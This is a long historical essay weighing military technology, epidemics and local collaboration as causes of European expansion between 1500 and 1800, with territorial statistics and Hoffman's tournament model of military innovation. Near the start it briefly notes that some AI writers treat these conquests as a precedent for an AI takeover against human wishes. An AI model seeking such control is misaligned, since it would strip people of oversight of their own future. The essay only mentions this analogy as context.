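# Whether early European expansion rested on military superiority or local collaboration

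## What has to be explained, and the rival explanations

In the early modern period, between about 1500 and 1800, a few western European states and trading companies took over much of the Americas, built forts and trading posts along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and put armed ships on every ocean. Meanwhile, Russia spread overland across Siberia. The period ends with industrialisation, which gave European armies steam-powered gunboats and repeating rifles and makes their later victories much easier to explain.

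The earlier victories are harder to explain. The expeditions were small, often a few hundred men, and the states that sent them were not obviously the strongest of their day. Historians disagree about whether the main cause was better weapons and organisation, epidemics, or the help and tolerance of local powers. Some writers on artificial intelligence have joined the dispute because they treat the conquests as a precedent for an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. They reason from a capability gap, a difference in what two parties can do, so their argument depends on how much of the European success such a gap explains.

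Europeans controlled about 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, uses the earlier figure to argue that industrialization, the most obvious explanation, cannot account for European expansion before 1800. The Industrial Revolution had barely begun in Britain by then and had not reached the rest of Europe.

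### A short chronology

Portugal came first in Asia. Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498, and in 1511 a Portuguese fleet captured Malacca, a port on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, although by Hoffman's account the defenders outnumbered the attackers nearly twenty to one. The Portuguese fortified the port at once. They wanted a share of the spice trade and to extort protection money from Asian merchants, and they made little attempt to rule territory inland.

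In the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, Spain and Portugal divided the world beyond Europe between them, before either had conquered anything on the American mainland. Hernán Cortés took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1521, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. The empires in these famous episodes covered a surprisingly small area. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, the political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997) measured the areas of large states, mostly from historical atlases. He gives the Inca empire 2.0 million square kilometres on the eve of the conquest and the Aztec empire 0.22 million, together about a sixth of the 13.7 million that Spain held or claimed by 1780. Spain added the rest slowly, over two and a half centuries. Russia expanded faster, from 5.1 million square kilometres in 1584 to 14.0 million in 1689, with nearly all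 of the gain in thinly populated Siberia.

English and Dutch merchants founded their East India companies in 1600 and 1602. Both were chartered companies, meaning privately financed trading companies licensed by the state to hold territory, make treaties and fight. British, French and Dutch settlers also followed the Spanish and Portuguese to the Caribbean and North America, where their colonies were small at first. By Taagepera's estimate, the thirteen colonies that later became the United States covered 0.11 million square kilometres in 1690, half the size of the old Aztec empire.

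Europeans conquered little of Asia before the middle of the eighteenth century. Spain ruled much of the Philippines, and the Dutch East India Company controlled parts of Java and the coast of Ceylon. Elsewhere Europeans held ports. The Mughal empire, which had ruled most of India, lost almost all its territory between 1690 and 1770, and the English East India Company was one of several powers that took its place. The company won the battle of Plassey in 1757 and in 1765 obtained from the emperor the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, a province with tens of millions of people.

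European expansion was much greater in the nineteenth century. By Taagepera's figures, the British Empire grew from 8.0 million square kilometres in 1800 to 31.8 million in 1910. Between 1878 and 1914, according to a lecture at London's Gresham College, European states added more than 8.6 million square miles, about a sixth of the world's land. The geographer Alexander Supan's figures, reproduced in INCOIS's *Colonial expansion 1876*, show colonial rule expanding from 10.8 percent of Africa in 1876 to 90.4 percent in 1900.

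### Where the 35 and 84 percent come from

Both percentages come from one page of a 1973 book by the historian D. K. Fieldhouse, who gave no source for either. Daniel Headrick repeated them in 1981, Geoffrey Parker repeated the 35 percent in 1996, and other writers took the figures from Headrick and Parker.

When Hoffman recalculated the figures, he got between 83.0 and 84.4 percent for 1914, which supports Fieldhouse's number. For 1800 he got between 36 and 51 percent, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia he counted as theirs. The difference is about 20 million square kilometres, more than the whole Russian Empire of the time. Hoffman kept 35 percent because it was lower than any of his own estimates. This was the cautious choice for his purpose, since a higher figure would leave more to explain.

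Both percentages include Europe itself, which is 8 percent of the world's land, and colonies that had already become independent, so neither measures conquest alone. The former colonies make a large difference to the 1914 figure. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)*, put the land ruled from Europe at 64 percent at its peak, which they date to 1925. Most of the gap between that and the 1914 figure is the independent Americas, where the United States, Brazil and Argentina alone make up about 16 percent of the world's land. Writers can easily miss this distinction. Macmillan's *Western Imperialism, 1880–1914*, a textbook chapter, describes almost 84 percent of the globe as "dominated by European nations" by the early twentieth century, although that figure includes the independent United States.

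Taagepera's areas allow a rough check on the figure for 1800. He puts the world's land, without Antarctica, at 133 million square kilometres.

| State | Area in million km² (year) | Share of world's land | Where most of it lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 15.5 (1796) | 11.7% | Siberia |
| Spain | 13.7 (1780) | 10.3% | the Americas |
| Britain | 8.0 (1800) | 6.0% | Canada, India, Australia |
| Portugal | 4.0–5.5 (1780–1820) | 3.0–4.1% | Brazil |
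| United States | 2.3 (1790) | 1.7% | North America |
| France | 2.1 (1800) | 1.6% | Louisiana |
| Total | 45.6–47.1 | 34–35% | |
| Qing China, for comparison | 14.7 (1790) | 11.1% | East and Central Asia |

The total reaches 34 or 35 percent even without Austria, Prussia, the Netherlands and the other smaller European states. Fieldhouse's figure is therefore about right or slightly low as a measure of the territory that atlases colour as European. (Taagepera says that his working definition of a state is a coloured patch in an atlas.) But Europeans controlled less land than the atlases show. British Australia in 1800 was little more than a convict settlement around Sydney, founded twelve years earlier. Taagepera notes that settlers effectively controlled about half of Argentina's present area in 1816 and all of it only by 1880. If they likewise controlled only about half of Spanish America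 as a whole, the European share in 1800 falls by about five percentage points.

The bigger problem is that land area is a poor measure of population. Spanish America and Siberia make up nearly half of the total in the table, and Brazil, Louisiana and the young United States raise the share to more than three fifths. Few people lived in these places. Hoffman cites estimates of 8 to 10 million Native Americans in Spanish America in the 1570s, alongside perhaps 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry. By common estimates, Mughal India and Qing China had more than two fifths of the world's people in 1700, and Europeans governed almost none of them until the East India Company took Bengal.

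Non-European powers also conquered quickly. By Taagepera's figures, the territory of the Manchus, who founded China's Qing dynasty, grew from 0.3 million square kilometres in 1600 to 14.7 million in 1790. They gained about as much land as Spain did, in less time, and with far more people on it. The Europeans seem unusual in how far from home they operated, and in having conquered so much in one hemisphere while holding so little in the other.

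### Three families of explanation

Many historians answer that Europeans fought better. The military revolution thesis, whose best-known advocate is Parker, holds that gunpowder weapons, new fortresses, drill and larger armies transformed European war and states between about 1450 and 1750. Sarah Kinkel's book review *Empires of the Weak* (2019) summarizes the argument that guns and new fortresses forced rulers to field larger and better-trained armies, which required bureaucracies to manage them. On this view, Europeans took the results overseas and used them to beat much larger forces.

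General military superiority means the ability to beat most opponents on land and at sea at comparable cost, which is a much stronger claim than an edge in one kind of fighting. Drawing on the historian Tonio Andrade, Hoffman notes that by 1700 European warships were probably more effective than Chinese war junks, but European infantry drill was no better than Chinese drill. Hoffman still defends a version of the military explanation, and he defines "gunpowder technology" as everything that made victory more likely, from weapons to training and administration. He defines it this broadly because pikes protected musketeers from cavalry and muskets were not much use without drill. But the broad definition makes his thesis hard to refute. For example, Hoffman regards horsemen with swords and lances as Pizarro's greatest advantage, and under his definition this counts as a success for gunpowder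 technology.

The second candidate is epidemic disease. Smallpox and measles had circulated for centuries in Europe and Asia but were new to the Americas. Historians call an outbreak in a population with no recent exposure to a disease, where nearly everyone can catch it, a virgin-soil epidemic. Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond built widely read accounts of European expansion around such outbreaks. Smallpox seems to have reached Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520, months before Cortés captured the city. It killed the Aztec ruler and left an inexperienced successor to face the siege. The explanation also applies to Australia and the Pacific islands. It does not explain Portuguese expansion in India, where both sides had the same resistance, and in tropical Africa disease worked against the Europeans.

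The remaining family of explanations concerns what local people did. Collaboration, in historians' neutral sense, is cooperation with Europeans by local rulers, soldiers, merchants or bankers for their own reasons. Deference means that Europeans accepted a subordinate place under a stronger local ruler in return for permission to trade or settle. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* (2018) that European expeditions overseas lacked the features of the military revolution, and that local support and, above all, deference explain the expansion better. InDepthNews' *Why Europe Came Out on Top* quotes him as writing that Europeans knew they stood little chance against Asian empires with far superior forces, and so deferred to their authority. The revisionists in this debate are the historians and social scientists who, like Sharman, deny that Europeans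 had general military superiority before industrialisation.

Hardly anyone relies on just one of these explanations. According to his publisher's summary in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, Sharman gives disease a large part in the Americas and grants that Europeans were supreme at sea, though he thinks they won that supremacy by default because states focused on land did not compete for it. Hoffman, on the other side, calls Cortés's native allies crucial. The two sides disagree about how much weight each cause deserves, and they are often explaining different things.

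### Going, surviving, winning, staying

The historian Bouda Etemad, in *Possessing the World*, asks separately what gave Europeans military superiority, what let them withstand tropical disease, and what let them control the people they ruled. It also helps to ask first why they set out at all.

The explanation for why Europeans went has to lie in what rulers and adventurers in Europe stood to gain. Epidemics cannot explain it. Hoffman argues that Chinese, Middle Eastern or South Asian invaders would have brought the same diseases to the Americas and had the same resistance to them, and Native Americans would still have died. Local allies cannot explain it either, since nobody in Mexico could side with the Spaniards until the Spaniards had landed.

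How Europeans survived is a separate question, and in some places guns had little to do with it. Europeans who went to the African interior often died within a year, mostly of malaria and other fevers. Palomar College's *Imperialism* dates the improvement to the 1840s, when British expeditions learned to take quinine every day. On the coasts of the great Asian empires, survival could depend on a ruler's permission, so deference helps explain it in a way that weapons do not.

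The military explanation has its best cases in initial victories. When Pizarro seized Atahualpa in 1532, he had 167 men against an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000. By Hoffman's account he had no native allies, so collaboration did not win that encounter. But the conquerors did have native allies when they had to hold what they had won. Four years later, 190 Spaniards held the city of Cuzco through a yearlong siege by an Inca army of more than 100,000, and Hoffman mentions the allies' help in a footnote. Malacca's fort survived a siege in 1568 with its defenders outnumbered ten to one. Hoffman considers such forts nearly impregnable, provided that ships could bring in supplies and men.

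Even on a single question, "cause" can mean several things. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it would have produced the outcome without the other causes in dispute. The difference matters in Cortés's final campaign against Tenochtitlan, when he had 904 Europeans, some 75,000 Native American allies, and thirteen brigantines, small armed galleys he had built to control the lake around the city. Hoffman argues that the allies could not have beaten the Aztecs alone, and that Spanish technology opened breaches in the Aztec lines that the allies had the numbers to exploit. If the Spaniards could not have won alone either, then both contributions were necessary, neither was sufficient, and there is no good way to say which contributed more.

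Hoffman goes further and takes the allies' choice to join Cortés as clear evidence of the power of his technology. That inference seems too quick. Their choice is evidence that the Spaniards brought something the allies lacked, but a small addition can decide an even contest, so the choice alone doesn't show whether the addition was large.

A cause can also matter without being necessary or sufficient. Smallpox at Tenochtitlan may be an example. It killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and enough Aztec warriors survived to hold the city for three months, so perhaps it only shortened the siege.

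These definitions suggest how to test the larger claims. A cause was not sufficient if conquest failed somewhere it was present. Portuguese forces with European weapons, for example, fought for decades in Angola without conquering the kingdom of Ndongo, a case Hoffman himself lists among the limits of the technology. A cause was not necessary if conquest succeeded somewhere without it, as when the East India Company took Bengal, which had no virgin-soil epidemic.

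## The military revolution: guns, fortresses, drill and warships

The best-known military explanation of European expansion began as an argument about Europe alone. In January 1955 the historian Michael Roberts gave his inaugural lecture, "The Military Revolution, 1560–1660", at Queen's University Belfast. He traced large changes in European states to the way Dutch and Swedish commanders taught their infantry to fight.

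Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, sets out Roberts's argument, which traces the growth of armies and their administration to changes in drill. In Roberts's view, sixteenth-century generals sent huge squares of pikemen against one another. Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch army, and later King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden used thinner lines of smaller units that fired together. Men in these lines had to move in unison, which took long training at the government's expense, so rulers kept standing armies rather than dismissing the men after each campaign. Commanders who trusted their troops not to run tried bolder strategies, with several armies in the field at once, which required many more men. Bigger armies cost more and needed more officials to run them.

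Parker accepted that armies had grown but rejected Roberts's explanation. The supposedly backward Spanish army already had small companies of 120 to 150 men, and it trained recruits in garrisons for a year or two before sending them to the front. In 1634 it routed the reformed Swedish army at Nördlingen. A bigger problem for Roberts was that armies had grown before Dutch drill existed, so drill could not have caused that growth. The emperor Charles V had 55,000 men at the siege of Metz in 1552, before Maurice was born, and Spain's army in the Netherlands numbered 86,000 in 1574, when Maurice was six. Parker attributed the growth to fortification instead.

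### From siege guns to larger armies

For about a century after cannon first appeared in Europe, they did little to shorten sieges. Gunners mostly fired over the walls to wreck the houses inside, and towns surrendered when the food ran out, as Rouen did in 1419 after nearly six months. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers 1993) argues that this changed in the 1420s and 1430s because of several improvements that reinforced one another.

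The most important improvement was probably a longer barrel. In 1400 the barrel of a large gun was roughly 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball was wide. By 1430 it was at least three times as long. The burning powder pushed the ball for longer, so the ball left the gun faster and struck with more energy, which rises with the square of speed. Gunners with longer barrels also no longer had to seal each ball in place with wet mud and wait for the mud to dry. Meanwhile, gunpowder makers learned to form their powder into grains, which burned more quickly, and a new smelting method made iron cheaper.

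The port of Harfleur held out against the English for more than three months in 1440 and against the French for seventeen days in 1449. The comparison is imperfect because the English had brought relatively weak artillery, but Rogers gives many similar cases, including Blaye, where French guns brought down the town walls in five days in 1451. According to a textbook from Rebus Community, Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494 with 18,000 men and forty siege guns, and the Italian states hurried to find a defence.

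Italian architects responded to cannon by developing the artillery fortress between about 1450 and the 1520s. Tall, thin walls were easy to hit and collapsed when struck, so builders replaced them with low, sloping banks of earth faced with stone. These banks absorbed the shock of a cannonball, according to *Fortresses*, a page on Dutch warfare in Asia.

A low wall is easier to storm, however, and a defender behind a thick parapet cannot shoot straight down at attackers at the foot of the wall. Defenders on a part of the fort that juts out can hit them from the side. Medieval towers served this purpose, but each tower blocked its neighbours' fire from reaching the ground directly in front of it. Even if gunners on the two neighbouring towers aimed so that their shots just grazed its sides, their lines of fire crossed some way in front of it, leaving attackers safe in the rough triangle between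 the tower and the crossing point.

A bastion is, in effect, a tower enlarged to fill that triangle. Its two long faces meet in a point towards the enemy, and its two short flanks join it to the main wall. Guns in the flanks fire along the wall and the face of the next bastion, so attackers have nowhere to shelter at the foot of the fort, provided that the bastions stand within range of one another. Later engineers added outworks in front. Parrott and Ágoston (2025), in *Introduction to volume III* of *The Cambridge History of War*, describe these as a way to stop besiegers bringing their cannon close enough to damage the main defences.

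According to Parker, an army could no longer take such a town by battering a hole in the wall and charging through, but had to surround it and starve it. This took a lot of men, because a ring two kilometres from the centre of a town is more than twelve kilometres long, and the besieger had to guard all of it while the garrison could attack at any one point. It also took time, and *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* stresses that commanders had to keep these forces together for longer and longer, and that wars turned into strings of sieges that lasted years and often settled little.

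Governments could find the men because infantry had become cheap. A knight needed costly armour and horses, but a pikeman's basic equipment cost little more than a week of his wages. Parker gives these figures for the number of soldiers that four states paid:

| Decade | Spain | France | England | Dutch Republic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1470s | 20,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 | – |
| 1550s | 150,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | – |
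| 1590s | 200,000 | 80,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 1630s | 300,000 | 150,000 | – | 50,000 |
| 1650s | 100,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 | – |
| 1670s | 70,000 | 120,000 | – | 110,000 |
| 1700s | 50,000 | 400,000 | 87,000 | 100,000 |

He says the armies of Europe's major states grew tenfold between 1530 and 1710. France's army did grow tenfold between the 1470s and the 1700s, but the armies of Spain, France and England together grew only about sixfold, from 85,000 men to 537,000. Growth was also far from steady. Spain's army shrank by five sixths after the 1630s, while France's more than tripled after the 1670s.

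The last step in the argument, from larger armies to stronger states, is the most contested. An army of 50,000 needed 50,000 loaves a day, at a time when only ten cities in Europe had more than 60,000 people. Someone had to collect the taxes, arrange the loans and keep the pay records, and when the money ran out the soldiers mutinied. Roberts thought that armies forced states to build the administration for this work, but Parker's chronology suggests that the causation ran both ways. Armies grew in the 1530s and then stopped growing until the 1580s, because no government could yet organise larger ones. Fortresses seem to have created the demand for men, while the state's capacity limited how many it could have. Parrott and Ágoston count the link between armies and states among the three main disputes in the field, alongside how much technology mattered and whether the revolution was European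 or global. Jeremy Black, a military historian and long-standing critic of the thesis, objects that war often weakened states, and he argues in *Global Military Transformations* (2023) that the evidence often contradicts the claim that war made the state.

Parker's mechanism also depended on geography. Rulers built the new fortresses where they expected attack, as in northern Italy, Hungary and the Low Countries. In central France, Germany and most of the British Isles, which had few of these fortresses, armies continued to fight battles. Jacob (2022) points out in *What Military Revolution?* that historians have been unable to confirm Parker's claims about fortifications and army sizes for all of Europe.

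### How volley fire worked

Parker gave less weight to Dutch drill as a cause of larger armies but still counted it among the innovations of the military revolution. In *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, Parker (2022) traces European volley fire to a letter that Count Willem Lodewijk of Nassau sent to his cousin Maurice in December 1594. The count had been reading Aelian, a writer of the Roman period who described how Greek armies drilled. He proposed that each rank of musketeers fire together and then march to the back to reload while the next rank fired, so that the first rank would be ready again by the time the last had fired.

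The minimum number of ranks is the time a musketeer needs to walk to the back and reload, divided by the time between volleys. Reloading was slow. A Dutch drill manual of 1607 divided the handling of a musket into forty-two numbered positions. If walking back and reloading took a minute and the commander wanted a volley every six seconds, he would need ten ranks, and 500 musketeers would fire fifty shots at a time.

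Under this system some of the men always have loaded muskets, so the enemy cannot charge during a pause. The system does not increase the rate of fire. If each man needs a minute per shot, 500 men fire at most 500 shots a minute however they stand. If practice cuts the minute to thirty seconds, five ranks are enough, so the same 500 men can stand on a front twice as wide and fire a hundred shots in each volley. This helps to explain why Parker wrote in 1976 that the technique had limited practical value until soldiers had a more accurate musket that they could reload quickly.

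Parker now rates volley fire much more highly. His main evidence is the battle of Lützen in Saxony in 1632, where Gustavus Adolphus died fighting a Catholic army. Both sides drew up their musketeers in ranks, and Parker calls it the first battle in history decided by musket volleys. Archaeologists have recovered almost 3,000 bullets from the field and examined 47 skeletons from a mass grave. More of these men had died from bullets than from blades. But about 6,000 men died at Lützen, so the grave is good evidence for only one part of the battlefield. The earlier Dutch record is also mixed. At Nieuwpoort in 1600 Maurice's musketeers beat back their attackers with volleys, but Parker himself says the army still had to retreat, and the Dutch then avoided land battles for decades.

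Volley fire was also easy to copy. Gustavus won with it at Breitenfeld in September 1631, and his Catholic enemies used it against him at Lützen fourteen months later. Parker sees such copying as a sign that the revolution worked through each side responding to the other's improvements. Hoffman similarly argues that constant war improved European weapons. Copying also meant that a tactical lead could vanish quickly against any opponent with muskets and time to train.

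### When did it happen?

Roberts put the revolution between 1560 and 1660. Rogers argues for a series of revolutions rather than one, each upsetting the balance that the previous one had created. In the fourteenth century, pikemen and archers ended the dominance of armoured cavalry. Siege guns then gave attackers the advantage, and the artillery fortress gave it back to defenders. The changes in drill and administration that Roberts described came last. Rogers borrowed his model, "punctuated equilibrium", from biologists who held that species change in short bursts between long periods of near stability.

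Black thinks that the major changes came either in the Middle Ages or after 1660, and that Roberts therefore chose almost exactly the wrong century. The French figures give him some support. He also warns, in *European Warfare 1494-1660 and the Military Revolution*, that a fixation on Spain, Sweden, Italy and the Low Countries draws attention away from eastern Europe and the British Isles. The medievalist Anne Curry suspects that historians disagree simply because they define the military revolution however they like, and each wants it to fall in their own period.

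Parker has since moved closer to Rogers's view. He now describes four bursts of change on land: guns that could smash walls in the 1430s, fortresses that could resist them in the 1520s, larger field armies in the 1540s and volley fire in the 1590s. He says they first came together at Lützen. He has also withdrawn the name "trace italienne" for the artillery fortress because he could find no one who used it before he did in 1972.

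These dates show that the complete system developed too late to explain the early conquests. Malacca and Tenochtitlan fell before the artillery fortress had fully developed and at least seventy years before Willem Lodewijk's letter. If the parts first combined in 1632, they did so a century after Pizarro captured Atahualpa.

### Parker's case overseas

Roberts had not considered overseas expansion. Parker addressed it in lectures in 1984 and in his 1988 book *The Military Revolution*, where he asked how western Europe, small and poor in natural resources, came to control more than a third of the world's land. The Mershon Center's *Revising ‘The Military Revolution’* lists the four innovations in his answer: mass-produced bronze artillery, sailing ships that could cross oceans and fire heavy broadsides, artillery fortresses, and infantry drill with volley fire. Parker accepts that many of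 these had medieval or non-European precedents, but argues that the scale of change in Europe was unique and that the innovations achieved more together than they would have separately.

He did not think all four mattered everywhere. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, write that the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru did not particularly need the military revolution. They fought few sieges and even fewer naval battles, against people who had no steel weapons or guns. Armed ships played only a limited part in the American conquests but were critical to European successes elsewhere. In the Indian Ocean the Portuguese met opponents with steel swords and firearms of their own, and no force the size of Pizarro's could have destroyed the Mughal empire. Only the artillery fortress was useful everywhere, because it let Europeans keep what they had taken.

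Subrahmanyam and Parker add a second phase for Asia, mostly after 1650, in which European powers competing with one another overseas developed further improvements that eventually allowed them to expand against India and later China. Before then, on this account, Europeans in Asia had strong ships and forts but no decisive advantage on land, and so were far from having general military superiority.

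For Spanish America and Siberia, nearly half of the European total in 1800, Subrahmanyam and Parker credit simpler advantages, such as firearms, cavalry and the cohesion of small units, against societies that had been isolated from them. These qualifications leave the military revolution to explain mostly sea routes, ports and the ability to hold on to conquests. In 2022 Parker nonetheless repeated his broad claim that heavy artillery, fortresses, warships and massed infantry fire were together essential to the whole expansion between 1500 and 1775. That claim is hard to reconcile with the article he co-wrote in 2008.

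Volley fire is the weakest of the four explanations. Ottoman and Chinese writers described similar methods, the Ottoman account dating from 1595. Parker replies that only the Dutch version led to Lützen. That may be true, but it is evidence only of what volley fire did in Europe. Volley fire apparently did not help the Portuguese in Angola. The historian John Thornton, in a chapter of Black's collection, describes soldiers there who fought in loose groups and kept moving in and out of range, so massed volleys had little to hit. A Portuguese governor tried to introduce European methods in 1618, with results that a later Portuguese officer called disastrous. By the late eighteenth century the Portuguese army in Angola fought the same way as its opponents.

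### Small expeditions and the missing revolution

In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman goes further and objects that the expeditions overseas lacked the revolution's defining features. Troop numbers support this objection for armies. Cortés's 904 Europeans were fewer than a single Spanish regiment on active service, which had 1,200 to 1,500 men, and about one percent of Spain's army in the Netherlands in 1574. Pizarro's 167 men were slightly more than one company. Forces this small did not need the mass recruitment, supply systems and war departments that were central to the military revolution in Europe. If Sharman is right, many theories that start from economic or social causes are also weakened, because they still rely on the military revolution to explain how European wealth or institutions led to conquests.

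The natural reply is that European ships and forts were used overseas even if European armies were not. *Fortresses* concedes that many of the revolution's innovations either could not be exported or looked completely different abroad, but argues that the warship and the fortress kept their value in Asia. Critics of the thesis partly agree. Jacob, who wants historians to abandon the concept altogether, accepts that new naval technology made European success possible, and Parrott and Ágoston call the ocean-going warship unarguably a European development.

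The reply works particularly well for forts. In Europe, the bastion led to larger armies because it let a small garrison hold off a large force. Overseas, the Europeans were usually the small garrison, so they could benefit from the design without bringing huge armies. The absence of such armies therefore does not show that the military revolution was irrelevant abroad. Nor does it show how well such a fort could withstand a large Asian army with cannon, which a Chinese siege on Taiwan tested in 1661.

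Together, forts and warships explain how a few hundred men could hold a harbour such as Malacca. Because forts cannot move and warships cannot leave the water, they don't explain how Pizarro's company came to control the highlands of Peru, or how the East India Company came to tax Bengal.

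## Why constant war in Europe may have produced better weapons

Gunpowder and guns came from China, and Ottoman, Indian and Japanese armies used them skilfully. If European forts, ships and firearms were better by the eighteenth century, Europeans must have improved the technology faster than the people who had it first.

The usual explanation is competition, and historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) gives the best-known version. Kennedy argues that Europe's states were persistent rivals, so each had to keep up with the others' weapons. In his account, competitive markets encouraged military innovation and also kept any one state from conquering the rest, which would have ended the competition.

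According to *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (Hoffman 2012), eleven European powers, including the Ottoman Empire, were at war an average of 71 percent of the time in the second half of the sixteenth century, 54 percent a century later and 29 percent a century after that. European weapons kept improving as the fighting declined, so the amount of fighting cannot fully explain the improvement.

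Hoffman accepts that competition mattered but thinks it leaves too much unexplained. European farmers sold their crops in highly competitive markets, yet their productivity hardly grew. India is a stronger counterexample. The states that replaced the Mughal empire as it broke up in the eighteenth century fought almost constantly, had an active market in weapons and soldiers, and quickly took up new weapons and tactics. But by Hoffman's account, most of those innovations came from Europe. If he is right, Europe had something that India lacked, since both had rivalry and markets.

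### A contest for a prize

Hoffman proposes a tournament model, in which rulers spend resources to win a prize in war, such as territory, a trade monopoly or glory, and improve their weapons by using them. European kings had good reason to compete because they enjoyed the glory while their subjects bore most of the burden. Between 1500 and 1790, no major European monarch lost his throne through defeat in a foreign war. Rulers also could not easily bargain instead of fighting, because negotiation would not bring them glory. Hoffman grants that rulers elsewhere in Eurasia had similar motives, so they explain why there was so much war but not why Europe moved ahead.

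The model has two rulers. Each decides at the start of his reign whether to arm for war, and if both do, ruler 1 can expect to gain

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

The expression for ruler 2 is the same with the subscripts swapped. The symbols mean the following:

- P is the value of the prize. The loser gets nothing.
- z₁ and z₂ are the resources that the two rulers put into the war, mostly taxes that pay for soldiers, ships, guns and forts. Ruler 1 wins with probability z₁/(z₁ + z₂), so a ruler who spends twice as much as his rival wins two times in three.
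- c₁ and c₂ are the political costs of raising each unit of resources, such as tax revolts or resistance from nobles. Ruler 2 is the one with the higher cost, if they differ.
- b is the fixed cost of setting up an army, a navy and a tax system in the first place.

A ruler who stays out pays nothing and wins nothing. If only one ruler arms, he wins the prize unopposed, for a net gain of P − b.

If both arm, each raises his spending until one more unit would add no more to his expected winnings than it costs him. Ruler 1 reaches that point when P × z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁, and ruler 2 when P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂. Adding the two equations gives total military spending:

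z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

Ruler 2's chance of winning works out at c₁/(c₁ + c₂), and his expected gain is P times the square of that chance, minus b. He will fight only if this gain is at least zero, which gives the condition for war:

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

War therefore needs a valuable prize, a low fixed cost, and rivals who find it about equally easy to raise resources. Suppose that the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10 and ruler 1's political cost is 1. The outcome then depends on ruler 2's political cost:

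| Ruler 2's cost (c₂) | Smallest prize that leads to war | Total spending | Ruler 1's expected gain | Ruler 2's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 90 | 33 | 34 | 1 |
| 3 | 160 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

Evenly matched rulers spend 25 each. If ruler 2's cost doubles, he still fights, but he wins only one time in three and barely breaks even. If it triples, he would expect to lose about 4 by fighting, so he stays out. Ruler 1 then gets the prize without spending anything on war and is far better off than against an equal, but nobody learns anything about weapons.

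### How spending turned into better weapons

Hoffman argues that before about 1800, armies improved their weapons mostly by using them and keeping what worked. For example, wars in the late fifteenth century led to lighter cannon on wheeled carriages, and the French tried to make their field guns lighter still after losing the Seven Years' War.

In the model, each unit of spending is like one random draw from a range of possible improvements. The range runs from zero to a limit that depends on what people know at the time, and the best draw becomes the new standard. If every improvement in the range is equally likely, a single draw reaches half the limit on average, the best of four draws reaches four fifths, and the best of nine reaches nine tenths. More spending gives better weapons, but each further gain is smaller. The next pair of rulers copies the best weapon and starts again from there.

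Because these gains shrink over time, mounted archery, which was more than two thousand years old, had little room left for improvement, while guns were new and had more. If each discovery also makes others possible, the limit moves and progress need not slow down. Hoffman considers a fixed limit more realistic until the eighteenth century. But with a fixed limit, a region that learns slowly and keeps fighting eventually gets close to the same limit as Europe, so Europe's lead over it would grow for a while and then shrink. Europe could keep its lead only if the limit moved or its rivals stopped learning.

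Hoffman derives four conditions for sustained improvement in gunpowder weapons:

- Rulers must fight often, which requires the inequality above to hold reign after reign.
- They must spend heavily, so the prize must be large compared with their combined political costs.
- They must spend mainly on gunpowder weapons rather than on older ways of fighting.
- They must be able to obtain other people's improvements cheaply.

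He argues that only western Europe met all four conditions throughout the early modern period. India shows why heavy spending is one of them. Suppose two Indian rulers are evenly matched, each with a political cost of 2, and the prize is worth only 50 because the winner's relatives may soon take the throne from him. With the same fixed cost of 10, they fight because the prize exceeds the 40 needed for war. Their total spending is only 12.5, a quarter of what the evenly matched rulers in the table spend, so they can learn much less even if they fight in every reign.

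This answer to Kennedy is neat, but the evidence for it is weak. Hoffman has no figures for Indian tax revenue. He infers high political costs from the new Indian states' struggle to control revenue that remained in local hands. Political costs cannot be observed directly anywhere, so elsewhere he infers them mainly from low wartime taxes. The economic historian Guillaume Daudin (2016), who admires the book in which Hoffman developed the argument, finds the formal model more of a distraction than a support, partly because it gives both rulers the same prize, while Hoffman's narrative describes European kings as especially valuing glory. The difference matters because a ruler who values the prize half as much will spend the same in a war as one whose political cost is twice as high, so low taxes alone cannot show whether a ruler faced high political costs or cared less about the prize.

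The model predicts that the Ottomans should have lost more often in the eighteenth century, because they raised less tax than their main European enemies, and that Russia should have done better, because it could draft serfs cheaply. According to Hoffman, the Ottomans lost 30 percent of their 23 wars between 1500 and 1699 and 56 percent of their nine wars in the following century. Russia's losses fell from 36 percent of 11 wars to 12 percent of 17. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the samples are tiny. If two of the Ottoman defeats after 1700 had been victories, the Ottomans would have lost 33 percent of their wars in that century, about the same as before.

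### Why China may have fallen behind

For most of the period, a single dynasty ruled China, and its neighbours were much smaller. Its situation resembles the last row of the table, where the weaker ruler stays out of the war and neither side learns from fighting. To fight a stronger but more distant opponent, China would first have had to build an effective navy, which would have raised the fixed cost. If the fixed cost rose above 25, even the equally matched rulers in the table would stop fighting.

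Hoffman explains Japan in the same way. Japanese warlords fought one another with muskets until the Tokugawa shoguns united the country in the early seventeenth century. The shoguns had no rivals left at home, and the failed invasions of Korea in 1592 and 1597 had shown that foreign conquest required a large navy. Japanese rulers fought no more wars, and their guns stopped improving.

China had a further disadvantage, in Hoffman's view, because its main enemies were nomads from the northern steppe. They had no cities to besiege and moved too fast for artillery. Infantry who chased them ran out of food. Muskets were hard to fire from horseback, so for a long time the best force against nomads was other mounted archers. An emperor who spent a tenth of his military budget on guns would get only a tenth as many chances to improve them as one who spent the whole budget on guns.

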